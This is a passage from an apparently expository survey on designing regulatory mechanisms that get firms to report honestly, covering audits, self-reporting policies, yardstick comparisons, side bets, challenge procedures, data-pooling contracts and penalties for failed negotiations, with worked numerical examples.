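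| Outcome | Old system | Change under the reform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Auditor's reading minus backcheck | −0.30 standard deviations | +0.21 | 0.07 |
| Pollution in the final survey | 0.08 standard deviations | −0.21 | 0.10 |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57.3% | +2.7 points | 2.7 points |

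The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants covered by the reform, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the reform reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

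The plants also polluted less, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties help to explain this, because a plant just over the limit seldom faced closure or the loss of its electricity, whereas one at more than ten times the limit did over 70 per cent of the time. The average reduction depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the high readings were real.

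Because every plant under the reform received the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The parts were also meant to support one another. Raising pay without backchecks, for example, would have given auditors more money for the same invented readings. There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But that comparison is over time rather than between randomly chosen groups, so something else could have changed at the same time.

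The experiment provides strong evidence about the honesty of auditors, but much less about the honesty of firms. Auditors wrote the reports, and about 30 per cent of plants filed none in a given year, although the law allowed the board to close them for it. The reform did not significantly change the share that filed. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that, over a longer period, the colleges doing the backchecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

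The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly by reducing pollution. These figures are tentative and depend on strong assumptions and an incomplete estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up.

### Charging firms that confess

An agency can do fewer audits if it gives violators a reason to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1991) added self-reporting to the standard model of fines and random detection in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1994.

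If the fine is 50 and the probability of detection is 0.2, a firm that has broken a rule and stays silent expects to pay 10. If the agency charges 10, or slightly less, to a firm that confesses, the firm has no reason to stay silent. Breaking the rule still costs about 10, so the threat of punishment deters violations as much as before.

Suppose 30 out of 100 firms break the rule because doing so is worth more than 10 to them. Without self-reporting, the agency investigates 20 firms chosen at random, catches 6 violators on average and collects 300 in fines. With self-reporting, all 30 violators confess and pay about 300 between them. The agency then has to investigate only 14 firms (20 per cent of the other 70) instead of 20. Another benefit, Kaplow and Shavell point out, is that violators pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger fine. The agency also learns about all 30 violations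 and can get the firms to put them right.

The arrangement depends on the agency's commitment to investigate silent firms. All 70 silent firms are innocent in this example, so an agency short of money will be tempted to leave them alone. If it cuts the investigation rate to 10 per cent, a violator expects to pay only 5 by staying silent and will no longer confess and pay 10.

A full amnesty would lead firms to confess even if investigations were rare, but it would also let any firm that planned to confess commit the violation without penalty. Aviation regulators and advocates of safe harbours for AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how much to protect people who report incidents.

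The calculation also assumes that the firm knows it has broken the rule. Suppose an internal check costs 1 and has an even chance of finding a violation. If the firm doesn't check, it expects to pay 5, which is half of 10. If it checks and confesses any violation for 10, it expects to pay 6, including the cost of the check, so it won't check. The charge for confessing would have to drop to 8 before checking became worthwhile. An agency that wants firms to check for their own violations must therefore accept somewhat weaker deterrence or penalise firms separately for failing to check.

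### Self-reporting under the US Audit Policy

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has lowered the punitive part of a fine for firms that find a violation themselves and promptly disclose and correct it. The EPA revised the policy in 2000. By 2021 it had set up a web portal that automatically processed disclosures of civil violations, while firms reported potential crimes separately.

The number of disclosures does not by itself show that the policy works. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they more often concerned reporting requirements and less often concerned emissions.

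Firms may have reported small violations and hidden large ones, or they may have disclosed what they found, with internal audits being better at finding missing paperwork than excess pollution. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it covers only violations that became known. Still, it gives good reason not to treat a large number of self-reports as evidence of complete reporting.

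Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that had reported their own violations and committed to self-policing. These firms later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the lighter treatment was justified.

An earlier version of the work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), reports more qualified results for facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. On average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the study found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities that already had clean compliance records, with no such evidence for those with worse records.

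Toffel and Short treat disclosure as a signal, which can separate good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find it too expensive to imitate. Signing a voluntary code of conduct costs little, so a regulator learns little from the signature. Admitting a violation costs more because the firm may have to pay a penalty and fix the problem. Toffel and Short's results for facilities with poor records suggest that regulators can't rely on even this signal unless they also have a record of past inspections.

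These studies are observational, and facilities chose whether to disclose. A facility with a new, more careful manager might have both disclosed violations and cleaned up without any penalty discount. Less frequent inspections can also make compliance look better because inspectors find fewer violations, though they are a less likely explanation for a fall in toxic releases. Neither compliance records nor toxic releases show whether a facility disclosed everything it knew.

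The evidence on whether inspections encourage firms to report their own violations is mixed. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities reported themselves more often after recent inspections or enforcement actions, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies. A separate analysis of disclosures under the same policy found no evidence of this effect.

Lighter inspection of firms that confess also lets a firm confess a minor violation to help hide a serious one, a possibility the simple model leaves out. Suppose a firm can confess a minor violation for a fine of 1 and also has a serious one that carries a fine of 50. If confessing the minor violation lowers its chance of an investigation from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected fine for hiding the serious one drops from 10 to 2.5. The firm then pays 3.5 on average for both. An agency could prevent this by continuing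 to inspect confessors at random, at the same rate as everyone else, and rewarding them only with a smaller fine for what they disclosed.

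## Several firms reporting at once, from 1985

Audits cost money and rarely reveal what disclosure would cost a firm. A regulator that oversees several similar firms can also compare their reports. This may be cheaper than auditing, but it fails if the firms all tell the same lie.

### Comparing similar firms

A local monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator bases its price on them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. Suppose three water companies have costs of 40, 50 and 60 per unit, and the regulator sets each one's price at the average cost of the other two. The company with a cost of 40 gets a price of 55. Because that price doesn't depend on its own cost, the company keeps any savings it makes and can't raise its price by overstating its cost.

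In equilibrium, each firm cuts its costs to the efficient level. Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. He compared it to the way Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, reimburses hospitals at rates that depend on the patient's diagnostic group.

A regulator could similarly base each firm's payment for its records on the disclosure costs that other firms report. No firm could then raise its own payment by exaggerating its costs. But disclosure costs often differ for reasons the regulator can't see. A firm with a cost of 60 whose peers all report 20 would be offered 20 and refuse, so this scheme may violate the participation constraint.

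### Bets on matching reports

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, found a way to use other parties' reports as well as a firm's own. They studied auctions in which the bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks. In many such auctions, the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. It does so by adding lotteries, or side bets, whose results depend on the other bidders' reports.

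Suppose a regulator wants records from two firms. Each firm's disclosure cost is 20 or 60 with equal probability, and the two costs match with probability 0.8. Each firm knows only its own cost. The regulator pays each firm the cost it reports and adds a bet in which the firm wins 10 if the two reports match and loses 40 if they differ.

If the other firm is honest, an honest firm breaks even on the bet:

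0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0.

A firm that lies matches the other report only 20 per cent of the time, so on average it gets

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30.

Honest reporting therefore costs a firm nothing on average, and a lie costs it 30. That would deter most lies, but a firm with a cost of 20 gains 40 by claiming a cost of 60. If the regulator raises the stakes by half, to a win of 15 and a loss of 60, a lie costs 45 on average and both firms do best by reporting honestly.

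With records worth 100 from each firm, the regulator then gains an average of 60 per firm, as much as if it knew each firm's costs. A flat offer of either 20 or 60 would bring it an average of only 40. The bets eliminate the information rent, and the regulator doesn't have to audit anyone or turn high-cost firms away.

### How the bets can fail

The stakes must rise quickly as the firms become less alike. If their costs match with probability *m*, the regulator must pay a firm 40(1 − *m*)/(2*m* − 1) for a match and charge it 40*m*/(2*m* − 1) for a mismatch so that, on average, the bet costs an honest firm nothing and a liar 40.

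| Probability that costs match | Win if reports match | Loss if reports differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 53 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.55 | 180 | 220 |
| 0.51 | 980 | 1,020 |

At 0.5, knowing one firm's cost doesn't help predict the other's, so no bet works. The bets are cheapest when both parties report the same fact, such as when an AI developer and its cloud provider both report the developer's computing use.

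The bets also require low-cost and high-cost firms to expect different reports from the other firm. Suppose a firm's cost is 60 only because its records contain a trade secret. It may expect the same report from its rival as a firm with a cost of 20 would, and then any bet is worth the same to both types. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that Crémer and McLean's result depends on a technical restriction on the parties' beliefs. They questioned how general the result is when a party's beliefs about others don't reveal its own preferences.

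Limited liability weakens the bets further. A firm that can lose at most 40 can accept only the original bet, in which a lie costs 30 on average. To keep low-cost firms honest, the regulator must pay them 30 instead of 20. They keep a rent of 10, which is still much less than the 40 they would get from a flat payment of 60. If the costs match with probability 0.55, the regulator must pay low-cost firms about 53 under the same limit, and the bets save it very little.

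Honest firms also bear risk, because they lose the bet whenever their costs differ. Suppose a firm would pay 3 to avoid the bet in the table's second row, and the amount it would pay to avoid a bet is proportional to the variance of the result. It would then pay about 40 to avoid the bet in the third row, which is as much as the rent the bet is meant to save. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a result by Robert that a seller can't extract the full surplus if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk.

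Lying together is a more serious problem. Suppose the stakes are 15 and 60, and both firms always claim a cost of 60. Their reports always match, so each receives 75. If one firm reported 20 instead, it would receive 20 and lose 60 on the bet, so neither wants to change its report alone. A low-cost firm gains 55 from this equilibrium but nothing from the honest one. The regulator gains only 25 per firm, less than it would with a flat payment and no bets. The firms may not need to discuss the plan, since each can work out that it pays better.

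Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, studied two identical firms that face yardstick regulation year after year. They found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. The reward may have to be large. If lying together earns each firm 40 a year, and each values next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's, colluding is worth 200 to each firm, and a single payment for breaking the arrangement would have to exceed that. Under the side bets, a firm instead pays 60 if it is the only one to admit a low cost.

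### Letting one firm challenge another

*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* argues that competitors are likely to know something about an established firm's private information, and that regulators should find a way to extract it. The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo designed a procedure for cases where the parties all know a fact but can't prove it to an outsider. One party reports the fact, another may challenge the report, and a challenge leads to fines and a choice that exposes a lie.

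Suppose firms A and B both know whether A's disclosure cost is 20 or 60. A reports a cost and receives that amount for its records unless B challenges the report. If B challenges a claim of 60, A pays a fine of 50 and the regulator offers it 40 for the records instead. Accepting this offer gains A 20 if its cost is 20 but loses it 20 if its cost is 60. If A accepts, the regulator gives A's fine to B. If A refuses, B also pays a fine of 50.

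B therefore gains 50 by challenging a false claim and loses 50 by challenging a true one. If A has low costs but claims 60, it can expect B to challenge. A would then pay 50 and gain 20 from the new offer, a net loss of 30, so it does better to report 20 and break even. If everyone reasons this way, A reports honestly, B never challenges and nobody pays a fine.

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) tested the Moore–Repullo procedure in a laboratory, with participants acting as buyers and sellers. Both sides knew the good's value in one setting and were slightly uncertain about it in the other. Participants lied in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew the value.

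*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) identified retaliation as a severe problem for such procedures. People facing a large fine for lying retaliated against those who had legitimately challenged them. In the example, A can punish B for a justified challenge by refusing the offer of 40. This costs A 20, but B loses 50 instead of gaining 50. If B expects A to retaliate more than half the time, it won't challenge, and A can safely lie. Raising both fines makes the problem worse, because A can then do more damage for the same 20. The title of an earlier version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), refers to this danger.

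The theory explained the participants' behavior once Fehr and colleagues added a desire to retaliate. The revised theory also helped them design a new procedure, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. These are laboratory results, and managers may be less willing than students to lose money out of spite. But firms in the same industry deal with each other for years, so they have more ways to retaliate and more to gain from a reputation for doing so.

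### Breaking an industry's silence

Retaliation also matters when a firm has evidence about the whole industry. *Securing Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) treats an industry's silence as a collective action problem. A firm can't take back information it has disclosed, and the regulator can use that information to regulate every firm in the sector. Silence is easy to maintain if all firms have the same interests, but harder if a rule would affect them differently or if they disagree about what the regulator will do with or without the information.

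A regulator can exploit the differences between firms, or it can reward or punish individual firms to make them disclose. Suppose a new rule would cost each firm 30, and evidence from any one firm would be enough to justify it. A firm believes that another will disclose with probability *q*, and expects its rivals to retaliate at a cost of *T* if it discloses itself. It will disclose only if the regulator offers a reward worth more than

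30(1 − *q*) + *T*.

If retaliation would cost the firm 10 and it is sure that everyone else will stay silent, the reward must exceed 40. If it thinks there is an even chance that another firm will talk, a reward of just over 25 is enough. The regulator can therefore save money by approaching several firms separately, so that each worries that another will talk.

Some firms need no reward to report. Suppose a firm already has the equipment a rule requires, so the rule would cost it only 5 and would bring it customers worth 20 from less prepared rivals. Its gain of 15 would outweigh retaliation that costs it 10. However, the regulator needs to check the firm's evidence, because the firm also has a reason to exaggerate the case for the rule.

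Coglianese and colleagues conclude that both strategies work best informally and out of sight, because other firms are likely to punish any "squealer". In the example, if the firm could disclose in secret and avoid retaliation, the necessary reward would drop from 25 to 15. *Seeking Truth for Power* therefore argues that administrative law should preserve some opacity in the regulatory process. But secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing whether the regulator is buying useful evidence or doing a favour for a friend. It also prevents other firms from correcting false claims about the industry.

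### Disclosing to avoid a rule

The regulator can threaten all the firms with a rule unless they disclose more, instead of rewarding one firm. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each firm's manager chooses how accurate its future reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to fully accurate. The regulator sees both choices and decides whether to impose a minimum standard, which is expensive to introduce.

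Without this threat, the managers may prefer to reveal little. Suppose each firm returns 2 per unit invested with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, while a safe investment returns 1. With no information, the investor expects 1.2 from either firm and invests. A bad report would stop the investor from investing in that firm only if it were more than 60 per cent accurate. The managers want investment and dislike unpredictable changes in it, so they may choose reports too vague to affect the decision.

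When the regulator threatens to impose a rule, the firms disclose more, in most cases just enough that the rule would no longer be worth its cost. The cheaper the rule would be, the more they must disclose to prevent it.

If the rule would be expensive, both firms can prevent it by disclosing equally. If it would be cheaper, preventing it may require one firm to disclose more than the other. One firm then does better than the other, so each may wait for its competitor to disclose more. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that this free-riding may be an important reason why self-regulation fails. However, a regulator may only need to persuade a few market leaders to take part.

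The threat of the rule can work better than the rule itself. If the investments are fairly safe, one firm may disclose everything, which is more than preventing regulation requires. Investors are then better off than under the rule, because nobody has to pay to introduce it.

The historical cases that Suijs and Wielhouwer mention are mixed. US companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission threatened to act, but the disclosures remained inadequate and further regulation followed in 1996. In 2007, a former head of the commission warned hedge funds that regulation was coming. The funds did not disclose enough to prevent it, and the United States and the European Union later imposed new rules. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since many other things affected what companies disclosed.

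The model is about how much firms disclose, not whether they lie. Everyone can see how accurate a firm's reports will be, and the firm must publish whatever result its chosen method produces. A regulator that relied on such a threat would still need a way to detect false reports.

### Bargaining with several firms

A regulator that negotiates with several firms must also decide whether to meet them separately or together. Nash's product rule extends easily to any number of parties. It picks the agreement that maximises

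(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

with *u* and *d* as in the two-party rule. In a money bargain like the running example, all the parties again receive equal gains.

Suppose two firms each have a disclosure cost of 20. In separate talks, each firm and the regulator expect the other firm to sign, so they bargain over what this firm's records add to the other's. In joint talks, all three parties must agree or the deal fails. If the firms form a bloc, they bargain with the regulator as a single party and share their gains equally. The table gives the gains under the Nash rule.

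| Value of the records to the regulator | Separate talks | Joint talks | Firms as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set 100, both 150 | Regulator 80, each firm 15 | 37 each | Regulator 55, each firm 27.5 |
| One set 100, both 200 | Regulator 80, each firm 40 | 53 each | Regulator 80, each firm 40 |
| One set 50, both 200 | Regulator 30, each firm 65 | 53 each | Regulator 80, each firm 40 |

If the two firms' records overlap, the regulator does best by negotiating with each firm separately, because it can get most of what it needs from either one. But if it needs both sets of records, perhaps to trace a fault that involves both firms' products, separate talks are its worst option, because each firm can demand a lot for completing the set. The regulator would then rather negotiate with the two firms as a bloc.

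Forming a bloc doesn't always help the firms. In joint talks they are two of the three parties and receive two thirds of the gains, but as a bloc they count as one party of two and receive only half. This result comes from treating every party alike. Real firms may gain other advantages by combining, such as sharing lawyers or agreeing on a story.

The format also affects how much a firm gains by exaggerating its cost. In separate talks, an extra unit of claimed cost brings it half a unit, as with a single firm. In joint talks, it brings two thirds of a unit with two firms and nine tenths with nine, because all the other parties help cover the claim. But joint talks, unlike separate ones, give the other firms a reason to dispute the claim. If the two firms in the bloc first reimburse each other's claimed costs and then split the rest, an extra unit brings the exaggerating firm three quarters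 of a unit and costs its partner a quarter.

Joint talks also break down more easily. If each of ten firms independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the terms, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten will accept. A regulator that doesn't need every firm's records should therefore avoid giving each firm a veto.

### Pooling data among contributors

Organisations that share data face a similar bargain over who should supply how much. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, studied parties that want to estimate the same averages but have different data collection costs. These costs are public, so the parties can lie only about the data. Each party wants to minimise the sum of its estimation error and its collection costs.

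In one of the illustrations by Clinton and colleagues, three parties pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per measurement. Under the formulas, the party that pays least would have a combined loss of about 3.6 if it worked alone. To minimize the group's total loss, that party would have to collect all the data, about 95 measurements, which would raise its own loss to about 4.2. The other two would spend nothing and lose only about 1 each. The party doing all the work would refuse, so Clinton and colleagues look for divisions of work that leave nobody worse off than working alone. They also use ideas from axiomatic bargaining to make the division fairer.

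To keep the parties honest, the mechanism compares each one's data with the others'. This requires enough parties to collect each kind of data, even when one of them could do it more cheaply. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning it is each party's best choice if the others are honest too. Clinton and colleagues prove that no worthwhile mechanism of this kind can make honesty a party's best choice whatever the others do.

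That work assumes the data follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed a comparison that works for many other kinds of data, including text and images. In the simplest version, the mechanism picks one number at random from the other parties' data. It then uses a party's submission to predict what share of the others' remaining data lies at or below that number. The party's penalty is the square of the prediction error.

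Suppose the number is 10 hours, and 32 per cent of the incidents that other parties reported lasted that long or less. If a party's honest data lead to a prediction of 30 per cent, its penalty is 0.0004. If it falsifies its data and the prediction becomes 60 per cent, the penalty is about 0.078. The mechanism already makes the best possible prediction from genuine data, so a party can't expect to improve on it by inventing records.

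Adding genuine records improves the prediction. An honest party with 100 records of its own and 900 for comparison faces an average penalty of at most about 0.0028. With 400 of its own, the limit falls to about 0.0009. This version requires the designer to know how likely different data distributions are. A simpler version doesn't, but it makes honesty only approximately the best choice, and the possible gain from lying shrinks as the parties submit more data. In experiments with simulated data, text and images, parties that padded their data with artificial records, including ones from generative AI models, received larger penalties than honest ones.

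*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) instead uses data as the reward. Each pair of parties swaps records one for one, up to the smaller party's total. If one hospital has collected 100 records and another 60, each receives 60. If the second hospital had collected none, it would receive none, whereas unrestricted sharing would give it all 100 of the first hospital's records.

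The parties report their collection costs and how much they value data, and the mechanism calculates how much each should collect. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the mechanism can enforce these amounts, or if it can only exclude parties that submit too little and give no credit for submitting more. With no enforcement, a party can pretend to be unwilling to collect much, so the mechanism assigns more to the others. The party can then collect more than it said it would and swap its data for the extra data the others collected. The model covers private costs but not fabricated records, since a party can only choose how many real records to submit.

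Competitors may also withhold data because sharing it improves their rivals' products. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a contract that raises the accuracy of every firm's predictions by the same proportion, so that none gains market share at another's expense. The firm with the most data receives all the pooled data, and the others receive enough to match its proportional gain in accuracy.

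Suppose two firms have 6,000 and 4,000 records, and accuracy grows with the square root of the number of records. Under the contract, the larger firm ends up with 10,000 and the smaller with about 6,667, and both become 29 per cent more accurate. If the smaller firm hides 1,000 records, it ends up with 5,500 and its rival with 9,000, so it hurts itself more than its rival. If the larger firm hides 1,000, it still ends up with 10,000, but the smaller firm gets 7,200 because the contract now treats the two as closer in size.

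Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm can't gain by hiding data if each additional record improves accuracy less than the one before. They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, where this condition did not hold perfectly. Sharing raised the firms' calculated profits by 8 to 68 per cent. A firm hiding data alone could gain at most 0.04 per cent, and when two firms hid data, either could gain at most 1.4 per cent. The contract itself doesn't stop firms from claiming data they lack. The requirement to hand over everything they declare does, but a firm could still invent records.

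### When a regulator receives the data

Contributors to a data pool want accurate data from it, so a mechanism can punish a contributor whose data looks suspicious by giving it less or worse data in return. A firm reporting to a regulator may prefer the regulator to know less. Withholding an accurate estimate of industry-wide accident rates would hardly punish such a firm, so the regulator has to tie money, inspections or some other concession to the comparison of firms' reports.

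Collective lying is also a greater danger here than among hospitals that pool research data. If every hospital invents its records, they all get useless estimates, but if every firm in an industry leaves out its worst incidents, the reports still match and all the firms may escape a stricter rule. Comparing reports makes honesty a firm's best choice only when the other firms are honest, so the regulator needs some evidence from outside the industry, such as audits of a random sample or records from customers.

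Comparing reports can also penalise an honest firm for being unusual. The pooling mechanisms assume that all parties draw their data from the same source, but one firm's product may be more dangerous than the rest. Suppose 60 per cent of its incidents cause injury, compared with 30 per cent elsewhere. Under a squared penalty like Clinton and colleagues', the firm would incur a penalty of about 0.09 for reporting honestly, and it could avoid nearly all of that by copying the industry average. The regulator would then lose the report it most needed, so it would do better to investigate a mismatch than to fine the firm automatically.

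A regulator can give firms some of a contributor's incentive by offering something in return, such as industry-wide statistics that only participating firms receive. Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, analysed a similar arrangement, in which a platform combines competing suppliers' information about demand and returns a forecast to those that take part. With only two identical suppliers, neither will share if the forecast comes from their reports alone, even if the platform adds random noise to protect them. Sharing becomes worthwhile if the platform also contributes good enough information of its own. With more suppliers, the fear of losing access to everyone else's information can be enough to make them share. An agency with its own inspection data could make a similar offer, but Liu and Rahimian assume that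 suppliers who take part report what they know, so the offer would bring firms into the scheme without making their reports honest.

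## Penalties for failing to agree, from 1987

In most of the designs so far, a firm that refuses to take part is no worse off than before the talks. A legislature can change this by setting a penalty for failing to agree. Economists have also studied other ways to choose the disagreement point that make honest bargaining possible, beginning with work on joint ownership in 1987. A penalty reduces what the regulator has to pay for a firm's records, but it doesn't by itself make the firm honest about its costs.

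### What a flat penalty does to the Nash payment

Suppose the firm in the running example owes a penalty *P* if the talks fail. The money goes to the treasury, so the regulator doesn't count it as a gain. The firm's disagreement payoff is then −*P*, and equal gains under the Nash rule require

*p* = (100 + claimed cost − *P*)/2.

With a penalty of 30, the payment to an honest low-cost firm falls from 60 to 45, and the payment to an honest high-cost firm from 80 to 65. But each extra unit of claimed cost still adds half a unit to the payment, so a low-cost firm still gains an extra 20 by claiming a cost of 60. If the regulator keeps the penalty, payments fall by the full 30 instead of 15, and the reward for exaggerating remains the same.

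The penalty can even make exaggeration safer, because without it the talks end if the firm claims a cost above 100. Under the penalty, a firm that claims 120 can still expect a payment of 95, since it would appear to lose 25 by disclosing and 30 by refusing. If the regulator would believe any figure, the firm could claim just under 130 and receive almost 100, as much as it could have obtained with no penalty.

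Uncertainty about the value of the records also becomes a weaker deterrent to overstating costs. If the records were worth only 50 to the regulator, a claimed cost of 60 would previously have ended the talks. With a penalty of 30, the same claim gets the firm a payment of 40, while an honest low-cost firm gets only 20. A firm whose cost really is 60 would also disclose for 40, even though disclosure costs 10 more than the records are worth.

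### How a penalty pays for honest rules

A penalty is more useful when a rule already makes firms honest but costs too much to run. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform case, where the regulator's value *v* and the firm's cost *c* are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the efficient honest rule needs an expected subsidy of 1/6. If each side would lose at least 1/12 by walking away, an outsider running the rule can charge each an entry fee of 1/12, which covers the subsidy on average. The fee doesn't depend on what the parties report, so it doesn't change their incentive to report honestly.

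The two sides can also manage without an outsider. The firm discloses if *v* exceeds *c*, and whether or not it discloses, the regulator pays it

1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2.

If the regulator reports a value of 0.6 and the firm reports a cost of 0.3, the regulator pays about 0.39 and gets the records. If the payment is negative, the firm pays the regulator.

If a firm slightly raises its claimed cost, it loses the claimed cost times the increase, because the payment falls. It also becomes less likely to have to disclose, which saves it the true cost times the increase. The two effects balance only when the claim is true, so the firm can't gain by lying. The same reasoning applies to the regulator's report.

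Each side gains 1/12 on average under this rule. But a firm with a cost of 1 expects to lose 1/12, as does a regulator with a value of 0. Firms with costs above about 0.59 expect to lose, and they take part only because they would lose more by refusing.

If the law can penalise only the firm, the penalty has to be at least 1/6, and the first term in the formula drops from 1/4 to 1/6. The regulator then receives the whole expected gain. The firm breaks even on average, but expects to lose if its cost is above about 0.42.

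Smaller penalties help too. If the two sides' penalties total about 0.064, the best rule has to drop only deals in which value exceeds cost by less than 1/8, instead of 1/4. The share of the possible gain it achieves rises from 84 to about 96 per cent.

In all these calculations, the penalty applies to a party that refuses to join the procedure. Neither side is penalized if both report honestly and find that disclosure would cost more than it is worth, which happens half the time. A law that also fined firms in those cases would punish them for correct decisions or push them into wasteful disclosures.

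### The running example with a penalty of 30

When the regulator can dictate terms, a penalty of 30 changes the offer it prefers. A high-cost firm will now accept as little as 30 for its records, because it loses 30 whether it signs or refuses. A low-cost firm will accept −10, meaning it hands over its records and also makes a concession worth 10, such as agreeing to extra inspections.

| Penalty | Payment offered | Who discloses | Regulator's average gain | The same, counting fines | Low-cost firm's gain | High-cost firm's gain |
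|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Both types | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| None | 20 | Low-cost only | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | Both types | 70 | 70 | 10 | −30 |
| 30 | −10 | Low-cost only | 66 | 78 | −30 | −30 |

With the penalty, the regulator does better to pay 30 and get every firm's records than to go without those of high-cost firms. This becomes true once the penalty exceeds 20. Each extra unit of penalty saves the regulator a full unit if both types of firm sign, but only 0.6 on average if high-cost firms refuse.

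The payment of 30 doesn't depend on the firm's report, so the firm has no reason to lie. A low-cost firm still ends up 40 better off than a high-cost one, so the penalty has lowered both firms' payoffs without removing the information rent. Nobody pays a fine, but the high-cost firm is 30 worse off than if the regulator had never asked for its records. Averaged over both types, the firm loses 6.

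If the regulator counts penalties as income, as in the last row, it gains 78 from an offer that high-cost firms will refuse and 70 from one that every firm will accept. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this, because the gap stays at 8 whatever the penalty is. An agency that keeps the penalties for failed talks therefore has a reason to make talks fail, although letting it keep fines for false reports may encourage it to audit.

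### Choosing what happens if talks fail

The law can also change the disagreement point by changing who has a right to what. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied partners who jointly own an asset, such as a family house in a divorce. Each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The partners want to give the asset to whoever values it most and compensate the others.

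They can do this honestly, voluntarily and without outside money as long as no partner owns too large a share. A sole owner can only sell, so it always has a reason to overstate the asset's value. A partner with half may end up buying or selling, and overstating the value would hurt it if it bought. The partner with the least to gain from taking part expects, on average, to neither buy nor sell, and so needs no reward for honesty.

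Suppose there are two partners with shares *r*₁ and *r*₂, and valuations equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The subsidy that an efficient honest rule needs works out at

(*r*₁² + *r*₂²)/2 − 1/3.

If one partner owns everything, the rule's expected deficit is 1/6, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's case. With equal shares, the rule runs an expected surplus of 1/12. It breaks even when the larger share is about 79 per cent. Cramton and colleagues found that this break-even share rises to 82 per cent with 20 partners and 88 per cent with 200.

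Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that achieves the efficient result whenever any rule can. Each partner pays its own bid and receives the average of the others' bids, and the highest bidder gets the asset. Two equal partners who value the asset at 0.8 and 0.4 would bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the first would get the asset and pay the second a net 0.24. When shares are unequal, large owners also receive a side payment before the bidding. The designer needs to know the distribution of valuations to calculate this payment, and Cramton and colleagues concede that the partners probably know that distribution better.

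The idea came from a proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission to award mobile telephone licences by lottery, which in effect gave each of *n* applicants a 1/*n* share of a licence. Cramton and colleagues argued that the applicants would do better to join together, win the lottery for certain and then use the bidding game to decide who should have the licence.

A lottery could also serve as the disagreement point in talks about disclosure. If the talks failed, a random draw would decide whether the firm must hand over its records without payment. In the uniform case, any probability of disclosure from about 21 to 79 per cent would make an efficient, honest and unsubsidised agreement possible. The lottery would still be hard on high-cost firms. With an even chance of forced disclosure, a firm with a cost of 1 would expect to lose 1/2 by refusing to negotiate. In the bidding game,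 it would pay the regulator 1/3 on average to keep its records private, four times what it loses when each side pays an entry fee.

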